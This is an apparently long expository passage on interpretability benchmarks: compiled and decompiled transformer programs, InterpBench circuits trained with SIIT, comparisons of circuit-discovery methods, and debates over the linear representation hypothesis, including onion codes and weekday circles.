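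The restriction on layer normalization took longer to lift. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) lists assumptions of Tracr that don't hold in current architectures: MLP layers have constant bias terms, position codes are absolute, and values are not rescaled. Sah's compiler handles rescaling by storing a reference value r next to every value x. Normalization multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, which can vary more than 250-fold, so the ratio x/r stays the same. An MLP layer can approximate this division with a row of neurons whose scales grow exponentially, because multiplying the inputs by λ then only shifts the activity along the row.

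Sah used this compiler to add arithmetic circuits to two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. On a test of 1,200 six-digit problems, the models got 99.17% and 100% right, respectively, and they could continue ordinary text after the answer. A circuit with a known mechanism can therefore be built into a working language model. These circuits are still easy to find, because each occupies added dimensions (1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen) that it doesn't share with the rest of the model.

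In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small language model into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B, though Tracr's developers had thought that nobody was likely to compile a full one. The small model generates stories by predicting one character at a time. Chawla and Dhiman had restricted its training so that every hidden neuron outputs 1 if an integer sum z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary neurons can compute this exactly, as max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ). In the runs they tested, the compiled version produced the same characters as the original.

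The story generator's weights are an exact copy of a known source, but that source is itself a trained network with 5.7 million nonzero weights, and nobody has a readable account of how it writes stories. Compiling gives researchers a correct explanation to check interpretability claims against, but only if they understand the original program.

### Do trained transformers contain such programs?

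*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether ordinary training produces such programs. It reverses Tracr's process by training small GPT-2-style transformers, with one to four layers, and trying to extract a program from each. The experiments ran across 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and were tested on inputs of up to 150.

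The method first translates the network into a dialect called D-RASP, in which `aggregate` uses real attention weights instead of 0s and 1s. Every path through the network becomes a separate variable. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization, but the program can be extremely long. It had 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers and four heads per layer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string.

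Huang and colleagues then removed every line they could without changing the model's answers much, and replaced learned matrices with simple standard operations where possible. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's answer on at least 90% of inputs. The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which average the tokens seen so far and output the most common one. Decompiling a one-layer model trained on the same task produced an equivalent program.

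Some of the extracted programs match what theorists had predicted. Models that copy a string with no repeated symbols first record at each position which symbol came before it. They then find where the current symbol occurred earlier and output the symbol that followed it. Another model checks brackets nested up to four deep. It counts opening and closing brackets and allows another opening bracket only while the difference is below four.

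The sorting program is quite different from the one in Tracr, which counts smaller numbers to compute each number's target position. Here, each number the model has just output attends mostly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than itself, and the model outputs that one next. When no larger number remains, the attention spreads out and the model stops. Part of the difference comes from the task, since this model outputs one number at a time and Tracr's rearranges the whole list at once. Even so, a person who wrote and compiled a plausible sorting program would not have guessed how these models sort.

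For 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model stayed accurate on the longer inputs, and each of those tasks yielded a program. The other three tasks (parity, addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols) yielded no simple program. The parity model was right on 94% of inputs at training lengths but only 63% at lengths from 101 to 150, where guessing would give about 50%. *ALTA* and Chiang and Cholak's handwritten network show that transformers can compute parity, so the failure here comes from training.

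These results come from the best model for each task, so they don't give a success rate. For the eight tasks that worked, Huang and colleagues also trained ten models each that differed only in random seed:

| Task | Accurate on long inputs | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
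| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reversing, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Of the 80 models, 56 yielded a program. Huang and colleagues argue that models that handle longer inputs tend to implement short programs. The results in the table mostly fit this, but two of the interleaved-majority models yielded programs without reaching 90% accuracy on long inputs, and three of the pair-copying models reached that accuracy without yielding a program.

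The formal languages have more exceptions. Models for 14 of the 17 languages handled long inputs, but the method extracted programs from only 9 of them. In the other five, layer normalization could not be replaced with a fixed linear operation. One of these five models checks brackets nested up to three deep, although the models for depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs. The depth-three model may well contain a simple algorithm that uses normalization, in which case the method missed it.

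None of these models has a known correct program to check against, and a program that matches a model on 90% of inputs can be wrong about the rest. The evidence for the programs is still stronger than matching outputs alone, because the method derives them from the models' weights. The models are also small, and each performs only one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, but suggest that it might contain such programs for particular subtasks.

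Theorists have tried to predict which tasks have programs that training can find. Their main candidate for describing these tasks is C-RASP, a dialect of RASP built around counting. For balanced brackets, a C-RASP program counts both kinds of bracket, checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and requires equal totals at the end. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, note that C-RASP can also express majority but not parity. In the experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers stayed accurate on strings much longer than those in training if the language had a C-RASP program, but their accuracy quickly collapsed if it had none.

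One of Huang and colleagues' five exceptions is hard to reconcile with this account. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0. Jiang and colleagues give languages of this form as an example of what C-RASP cannot express and transformers cannot learn, yet the trained model scored 100% at every length up to 150. Perhaps few test strings ended in the long runs of 2s that make the language difficult, and the model relies on a shortcut that works for short runs. If it does handle long runs, it has learned something that no C-RASP program can express.

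## InterpBench: training a network to carry a known circuit

Compiled transformers look very little like trained ones because most of their weights are zero and every variable has a separate dimension. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that this undermines evaluations on compiled models, because a method could succeed or fail on them for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. They instead train a network by gradient descent while forcing it to carry out a circuit chosen in advance.

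### Choosing the task does not choose the mechanism

It might seem enough to invent a function, train a network on its outputs and treat the function as the ground truth. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two public challenges that show why this doesn't work. In the harder one, the function takes two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 112 and keeps a running score z, which starts at 0:

- Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
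- Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
- Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and z is now below −3.

The label is 1 if the final z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For x = 10 and y = 20, the first two steps give 3 − 2 = 1. The third step adds 2, because 10^1.5 rounds down to 31 and 31 leaves a remainder of 7. The fourth does not apply, so z is 3 and the label is 1.

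Casper trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labeled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Contestants had to recover the function from the network. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network uses a much simpler method. It has a learned number for each value of x and another for each value of y, and it checks whether their sum passes a threshold. It does this twice, with different sets of numbers, and outputs 1 if both sums pass. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced every internal value that should not matter under this explanation with a value from another input, performance was still about 94%.

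Nothing in this mechanism resembles the function's squares, roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorized its training pairs and interpolated between them, so nobody could recover the function from the weights. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" and as a counterexample to the idea that networks are fundamentally inducing programs.

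The other challenge had a different result. Casper had trained a small image classifier to output 1 for handwritten digits either very close to a certain image or very far from it, and 0 for the rest. The same two researchers found that it had developed detectors for the image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and that it output 1 when either kind responded. A network trained on a known function therefore may or may not compute it in a recognizable way. Finding out requires interpreting the network, but the ground truth was supposed to check that interpretation.

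### Interchange intervention training

To control the network's mechanism as well as its outputs, Gupta and colleagues started from *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). To find out whether a trained network followed a certain algorithm, researchers had to guess which parts of the network stood for which of the algorithm's variables. A wrong guess could make them miss structure that was there, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. IIT instead fixes the correspondence first and then trains the network to fit it.

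The method needs a simple high-level model H, such as a program, and a map Π that assigns each variable V in H to a set of components Π(V) in the network N. Each training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. Both models run on b, except that V in the program and Π(V) in the network take the values they would have had on s. This is activation patching, applied to the program and the network at once. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are:

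L_IIT = Σ Loss( H on b with V from s, N on b with Π(V) from s )

Suppose the program adds three numbers by first computing u = p + q and then u + r. With the base (1, 1, 5) and the source (2, 4, 0), patching u gives 6 + 5 = 11. The network must also output 11 when the components assigned to u are patched. A network that added the numbers in a different order would give a different answer under this patch.

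When the loss is zero, patching the assigned components has exactly the effects that the program predicts. Geiger and colleagues originally meant the method to produce better networks, not test cases. It did better than multi-task training and data augmentation on an image task, a navigation task and a language-inference task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes.

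### The units outside the circuit

IIT never patches components that have no counterpart in the program. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-unit network that should compute 3x + 2, where only one unit belongs to the circuit. The network can produce the correct output every time and pass every test on that unit while the other two still affect the output.

For example, suppose that unit A holds 3x + 2, unit B holds x, unit C holds −x, and the output is the sum of all three. On x = 1 the output is 5, which is correct. If you patch A with its value from x = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program, so the IIT loss is zero. But if you patch B from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B is supposed to play no part in the computation. A circuit-discovery method that included B would be marked wrong against the answer key, even though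 B does affect the network's output.

Gupta and colleagues repaired this by adding a *strictness loss*. At each step they also choose a component C outside the map, patch it from s, and penalize any departure from the correct answer y_b for the base input:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N on b with C from s )

In the example, patching B changes the output by s − x, so the loss reaches zero only if B stops varying with the input. A third term trains the network to give correct answers when nothing is patched. The whole procedure is called *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT). Inferring "this circuit is the whole mechanism" from a zero IIT loss requires assuming that everything else is idle. SIIT turns this previously unstated assumption into an explicit condition, a kind of repair that Lakatos called lemma incorporation.

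Two percentages measure success. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often the network and the program agree when researchers patch corresponding parts of both. *Strict interchange intervention accuracy* (SIIA) is how often the network's output stays the same when they patch a component outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both measures reached 100% on validation data.

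### What the benchmark contains

InterpBench has 86 models. For all but one, the high-level model is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a RASP program. The programs perform tasks such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", removing repeated tokens or flagging spam keywords. The remaining model carries a simplified version of the name-completion circuit from GPT-2 Small. The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the compiled ones, so some heads are deliberately left out of the circuit.

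The main evaluation used 16 of the program-based models. In 14 of them, patching a single component outside the circuit changed at most 1% of the outputs, and the worst case in the other two was 9%. In models trained with IIT alone, some components outside the circuit had much larger effects. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 Small with the published name-completion circuit. Patching a component in that circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

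The planted circuits look less complete under harsher tests. In the "fraction of x" model, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit at once with their averages. None of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin given that the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1. A model that only has to copy its input was right 63% of the time after the same treatment. They point out that replacing so many activations can push any network into an abnormal state. But a component that never varied would equal its own average, so the results suggest that some outside components still vary, and that these variations together change the output even though each is harmless alone.

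Setting single components to zero also had large effects in some models. This is less worrying, because the strictness loss lets the rest of the network rely on a constant contribution from a component, and zeroing the component removes that contribution. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider this kind of test unreliable.

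### How closely the models resemble trained ones

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with networks trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the "fraction of x" task, they measured the KL divergence between each model's weight distribution and the ordinary network's, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The compiled model scored 6.87 and the SIIT model 0.16. Matching weight distributions are weak evidence of similarity, though, since shuffling the weights in a matrix would keep the distribution the same but destroy whatever the network computes.

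For their other comparison, they ran a circuit-discovery method at many levels of strictness, disabled every component it rejected, and recorded how accurate the model remained. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracies of ordinary models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of SIIT models and 0.57 with those of compiled models. The correlation was 0.86 for models trained with IIT alone, so the stricter training may reduce realism somewhat, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

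### Ranking the circuit-discovery methods

Because the correct circuit is known, researchers can score methods on whether they find it. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) patches one connection, or edge, at a time and removes it if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn what can be switched off, with one version for components and another for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the network's gradients to estimate every edge's patching effect at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients taken at several points between two inputs.

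The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues later reran the same five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench.

| Method | How often ACDC scored higher (Gupta and colleagues) | p-value | Median AUROC (Tan and colleagues) |
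|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| Edge SP | 54% | 0.03 | 0.855 |
| Node SP | 74% | 0.0004 | 0.848 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 | 0.960 |

Earlier comparisons on circuits people had found by hand could not establish whether ACDC or node SP performed better. On InterpBench, ACDC is clearly better, with a p-value of about 0.0004. Its advantage over edge SP is much less certain, since a p-value of 0.03 is unremarkable among ten pairwise comparisons. ACDC and EAP-IG are statistically indistinguishable.

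Plain EAP may have come last in the original test because of how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained them to 100% on both accuracy measures. Gradient-based methods would then have little to work with. A defender of EAP could call the test unfair and make an exception for networks with very small gradients. That exception would be legitimate, because anyone can measure a network's gradients without knowing whether EAP works there. But EAP did well in the rerun, on models trained by the same procedure, so small gradients are probably not the whole explanation. The two tests also differ in their selection of models and in their settings.

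The ranking also depends on how researchers compute the score. The medians in the table use every possible cutoff for EAP and EAP-IG, and 16 settings for the other three. When Tan and colleagues used only ten fixed circuit sizes, EAP-IG came first and ACDC fell behind two new methods they had introduced. A method can also score high and still make many mistakes, because true circuits are small. The median one contains 5.7% of the edges. When each method could select no more edges than the true circuit has, ACDC had the highest median precision, at 71%, and found a median of 56% of the true edges.

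### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate many overlapping features, and suggested training models that each contain many circuits.

A follow-up project tried this with four hand-designed tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and keeping only the first occurrence of each token. The developers first trained each circuit into its own transformer to check that it could be learned. They then combined several programs into one high-level model and trained a single transformer to match it. A token at the start of the input indicates the task, and a dedicated attention head reads it. The circuits use separate attention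 heads but share MLP layers because the developers hoped that single neurons would take part in several tasks.

Combining the tasks caused problems that single circuits don't have. For example, patching the task token can leave the network doing the bracket task on a letter, so the developers replaced mismatched tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary. They also worried that components outside the circuit might learn to compensate for one another, since SIIT patched only one of them at a time, so they began patching a random half of these components together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added after their main evaluation.

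The project ended before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on the models or checked whether the tasks really shared neurons. Its developers also saw that if an autoencoder failed to find the planted variables, either the autoencoder could be at fault or the training might not have planted them as intended. With a compiled model, only the autoencoder could be at fault.

### Whether the scores carry over

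The main remaining objection is that training toward a chosen circuit produces unusually tidy networks. SIIT removes the small, scattered effects that make the boundary of the GPT-2 Small circuit so unclear, and it discourages the kind of backup behavior that Wang and colleagues found there. A method can therefore do well on InterpBench without having to handle either.

The planted circuits are also small and repetitive. Khan and colleagues count an average of 1.94 components per circuit across the 84 InterpBench models they used. Tan and colleagues excluded one of these models as defective and another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others, which leaves 35 distinct circuits. Many of the programs differ only in which function, such as a cube or a cosine, they apply to each number in a list, and this probably explains much of the duplication. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues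 (2025), whose benchmark *MIB* is based mainly on trained language models, also describe InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple.

Selection may skew the collection further toward simple circuits. When Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more programs, only eight yielded usable models. One program did not compile in time, and the models for the other 21 failed to reproduce their programs' behavior after being reloaded from saved weights. If programs with more complicated circuits fail more often, a benchmark built this way will underrepresent them.

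Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for larger models, but argue that a method which cannot find the circuit in these networks will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model either. That would follow if the built networks were easier to interpret in every respect. They may not be, because their gradients are very small, and a gradient-based method could fail on them but still work on a network with ordinary gradients.

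Nobody can directly test whether the ranking holds for language models, because their circuits are unknown. Mueller and colleagues score methods on trained models by how well the selected circuits preserve behavior. They also trained a separate InterpBench-style model for the name-completion task so that they could count correct edges. Attribution methods, such as EAP, and methods that learn what to switch off, such as SP, did best across their benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found a different order, but the two benchmarks compare different sets of methods, and a circuit can preserve a behavior without containing the right edges.

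Khan and colleagues also compared built and trained networks, but on the problem of explaining what each component of a given circuit does. Their language-model agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by patching. On the InterpBench circuits, the agent's descriptions scored an average of 0.58 out of 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.46 with GPT-5.4. The trained network was Llama-3-8B, a language model, which has a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of those components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both, but ten components are too few to establish much, and the correct answers for Llama came from earlier researchers' analysis of the circuit.

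## Linear features: networks that store information in magnitudes and circles

InterpBench assigns each variable to whole components, such as attention heads. In ordinary language models, researchers more often look for a variable along a direction in activation space, using linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. They usually expect to find it there because of the linear representation hypothesis.

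### The strong and weak hypotheses

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current wording of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper from Anthropic. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that this wording leaves open how many features the hypothesis covers. The survey states the two readings as follows:

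- **Strong:** neural networks represent *all* the features they use by linear directions.
- **Weak:** neural networks represent *some* of the features they use as linear directions.

On the strong reading, one can write a network's internal state h on input x as

h(x) ≈ x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is a fixed direction and the number in front of it is the strength of that feature on this input. Two separate ideas are at work here. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, so that a single number describes it. The other is that features combine by simple addition. Circular features conflict with the first idea, and magnitude codes cause trouble for the second.

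### Two digits in one number

For example, a hand-built network can store two independent random digits, a and b, in a single neuron as h = a + b/10. If a is 7 and b is 3, then h is 7.3. A linear readout of this neuron has the form wh + c. Each digit has a variance of 8.25, so h has a variance of 8.25 + 0.0825 = 8.3325. The best linear readout explains 8.25/8.3325, or 99%, of the variance of a, but only 0.0825/8.3325, or 1%, of the variance of b. The best linear estimate of b is always between 4 and 5.

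A nonlinear decoder recovers both digits exactly. Rounding h down gives a, and 10(h − a) gives b. An ordinary MLP layer can do the rounding. For each whole number k from 1 to 9, two neurons compute

max(0, 10(h − k) + 1) − max(0, 10(h − k)),

which is 1 if h is at least k and 0 for every smaller value that h can take. The nine results add up to a, and a later layer can subtract to get b.

This network refutes the claim that a network can use a variable only if a linear readout can recover it. It also shows that a linear probe can fail to find b even when the network has b. The strong hypothesis is about what networks learn in training, so a network that nobody trained does not refute it.

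### Recurrent networks that store position as magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a similar code in trained networks. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. At each step t, the network updates its state by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ,

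where uₜ is new content, ⊙ multiplies unit by unit, and the gate zₜ sets how much of the new content each unit lets in.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. When a network starts to repeat the sequence, its state has to hold all of it. At each step of the repetition, the network also receives its previous output as input. The networks had 48 to 1,024 units and trained on a million sequences, with five runs per size.

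They first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace. To test this, they froze the network and trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then swapped the dimensions for chosen positions between two inputs. For example, replacing positions 1 and 3 of "X d Y c" with those of "b 4 a 1" should make the network output "b d a c". This worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest. A second guess, that the subspaces held pairs of neighboring tokens, explained the mid-sized networks but not the smallest.

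The gates suggested a third possibility. In a 1,024-unit network, different units shut their gates sharply at different times, which freezes each token in units of its own. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, and they built a toy model to show how it works. With token vectors x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the toy model stores

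h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

For the sequence "c a a", h is the vector for c plus 0.56 times the vector for a. The strongest token is c, so the model outputs c, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.56a. The model then outputs a and subtracts 0.4a, and the remaining 0.16a gives the last token. The factor must be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together weigh less than the current one (here 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … is about 0.67). The two-digit code works the same way, with a factor of 0.1.

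To find out whether the trained networks use such a code, Csordás and colleagues edited it. To replace the token at position j, they changed the state to

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new token] − E[old token]), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b,

where they learned the token vectors E and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b, but left the network alone. The direction of the edit depends on the two tokens, and the position affects only its scale. An edit counts as a success if the network then repeats the sequence with the new token in the right place.

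| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit: one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit: one subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit: magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The bottom row alone is weak evidence, because magnitude edits also work in large networks whose positions have their own linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because all the networks close their gates in order, and the learned scales can imitate this pattern closely enough. Probes provide more evidence for the small networks. On the final state of the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time, an ordinary nonlinear probe 4%, and a probe that removes one token at a time 97%.

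The most useful control was a set of 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. They learned the task perfectly, a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences, and the pair edit worked 95% of the time, compared with 41% for the magnitude edit. The linear tests can therefore find linear codes in networks this small. The control also shows that a small state is not enough to produce an onion without feedback, since the network uses each output to remove the layer that hides the next.

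Ordinary training produced the small GRUs, so they are a counterexample to the strong hypothesis when it is read as a claim about what training produces in all neural networks. They are weak evidence about language models, because Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. The paper notes that an onion suits a sequence that a network reads out in order or in reverse, but not a memory that it must consult at arbitrary points. However, it also argues that large language models may be under similar pressure, because they handle very many features in a comparatively small residual stream.

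### Circles for days and months

The best-known exception in language models is less drastic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two features together form a two-dimensional object, so their definition had to exclude mere pairs. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as two breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

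They grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and scored 1,000 groups for irreducibility. The groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Each forms a circle in calendar order when plotted in the right plane. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also has circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, so it has the circles but can't do the task. The researchers then fitted a map from the activations to the point

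(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7)

for day number d. They moved the activation to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as patching in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

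Their experiments are good evidence that the circle carries the day or month into the computation, but they don't establish that the model then calculates by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-ten arithmetic, rather than with a period of 12. This is compatible with the patching results, because a model could read the month from a circle and add by other means.

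It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation toward Sunday and "very late" shifts it toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

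They also moved the activation steadily around the ring at an early layer. The model's behavior hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation usually stayed close to one of them and moved toward the center, instead of settling in the gap between them. This evidence suggests that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are discrete to begin with, as the researchers point out, so a continuous quantity such as color might turn out differently.

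### Three ways to keep the hypothesis

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 wording, replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the old definition had combined two ideas, and he kept only one. Under the new definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Features may have any number of dimensions, so the circles now count as linear.

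This revision has the form of monster-barring, and Olah even recommends Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* on the value of letting definitions evolve. But it is closer to the tunnel formula for polyhedra than to Baltzer's definition, under which nothing could refute Euler's formula. It adds the number of dimensions as a parameter, and setting that parameter to 1 gives back the original hypothesis. It also restricts what a circular feature can look like. Along each ray from the center, the meaning must stay fixed and only the intensity can change. The inward movement that Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim later found for undecided prompts fits this restriction if confidence counts as intensity.

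Their result also makes the concession look less necessary for weekdays. Olah had suggested that continuity, such as a "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, would be a reason to speak of one multidimensional feature rather than several one-dimensional ones. With seven separate spokes, seven ordinary directions may describe the weekdays about as well as one multidimensional feature. But Engels and colleagues do not require continuity, so by their definition the circle could still be a single feature.

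The onion is a harder case for the new definition because the scale of a token's vector indicates the token's position, not its intensity. A defender could list "c in second place" and "c in third place" as separate features with parallel vectors. Both the onion and a + b/10 would then be sums of features. Olah considered ruling this out by also requiring that a linear function can recover each feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not confident that this condition belonged in the definition. The small GRUs remain a counterexample if the condition is included, but without it the definition admits codes that no linear method can read.

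Another response is to weaken "all" to "many" or "some", which is a vague form of exception-barring. Legendre at least specified which polyhedra his claim still covered, but someone who knows only that "many features" are linear can't tell whether the next feature they study will be. Smith first described the weak version as well supported, and later admitted that its uncontroversial part amounts to little more than the claim that the number of linear features is greater than zero. Smith also wrote that the essay's title should have said the strong version "is wrong".

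People can also restrict the claim to transformers, which excludes GRUs. Engels and colleagues already state the hypothesis only for pretrained large language models. Restricting the claim this way is also exception-barring, but it passes the first part of the test for a good rescue, because anyone can check whether a network is a transformer without knowing how it stores features. The second part is whether the restricted claim holds for new cases. The survey lists several studies that report nonlinear codes inside transformers, including spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Spirals, like circles, mainly challenge the claim that features are one-dimensional, so the hypothesis may still hold for transformers if it allows features with any number of dimensions.

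A restriction based on the reason for expecting linearity would be more informative. Smith mentions the usual argument, that a network can easily base decisions on directions. This assumes that later computation has to read each feature directly from the state. The small GRUs break that assumption, since they read only the strongest token and then remove it. Making the assumption an explicit condition would be lemma incorporation. The control networks give this condition some support, because they had the same 64 units but no feedback to help them remove tokens this way, and they learned linear codes.

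### Can the revised hypothesis be falsified?

According to Lee and colleagues, the number of new papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" rose from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025. They argue that most of these papers rely on something like the weak version, which no counterexample can refute.

They propose replacing the general hypothesis with statements about single cases. Each statement has to fix a model M, a location l in it, a set of inputs D, and a feature, which includes the correct value y(x) for each input, a way of scoring errors, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

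average error of W·h(x) + b, compared with y(x), over D ≤ ε.

This covers only whether the information is present in linear form. Showing that the model uses it also requires showing that an intervention on the representation changes the output in the corresponding way. GPT-2's weekday circle may contain the information in linear form, but the model's near-total failure on the weekday task gives no reason to believe that it uses the circle for that task.

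The two-digit code shows why all these details matter. With squared error and a tolerance of 5% of the variance, a is linearly represented and b is not. If we instead measure the accuracy of a linear classifier, which computes ten linear scores and picks the highest, it can identify a every time but b at most 19% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The definition of the feature matters just as much. On a perfect weekday circle, a linear readout recovers the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7) exactly but explains only about 66% of the variance of the day number d, counted from 0 to 6.

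Lee and colleagues give a real example, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece did poorly, with accuracies of 62% to 75%. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Under the weak hypothesis, the second result seems to make up for the first. Under the survey's definition, the claim that the model represents color linearly is still false, even though the separate claim that it represents ownership linearly is true.

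Researchers can therefore falsify the revised hypothesis one case at a time, provided that they choose the tolerance and the feature before they see the result. But they lose generality, because a statement about one layer of Llama 3 8B does not justify using a linear probe on another layer, let alone on a later model. Lee and colleagues accept this, and list as an open problem why some combinations of model, layer, feature and data give linear representations and others do not.

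### The cost of giving up linearity

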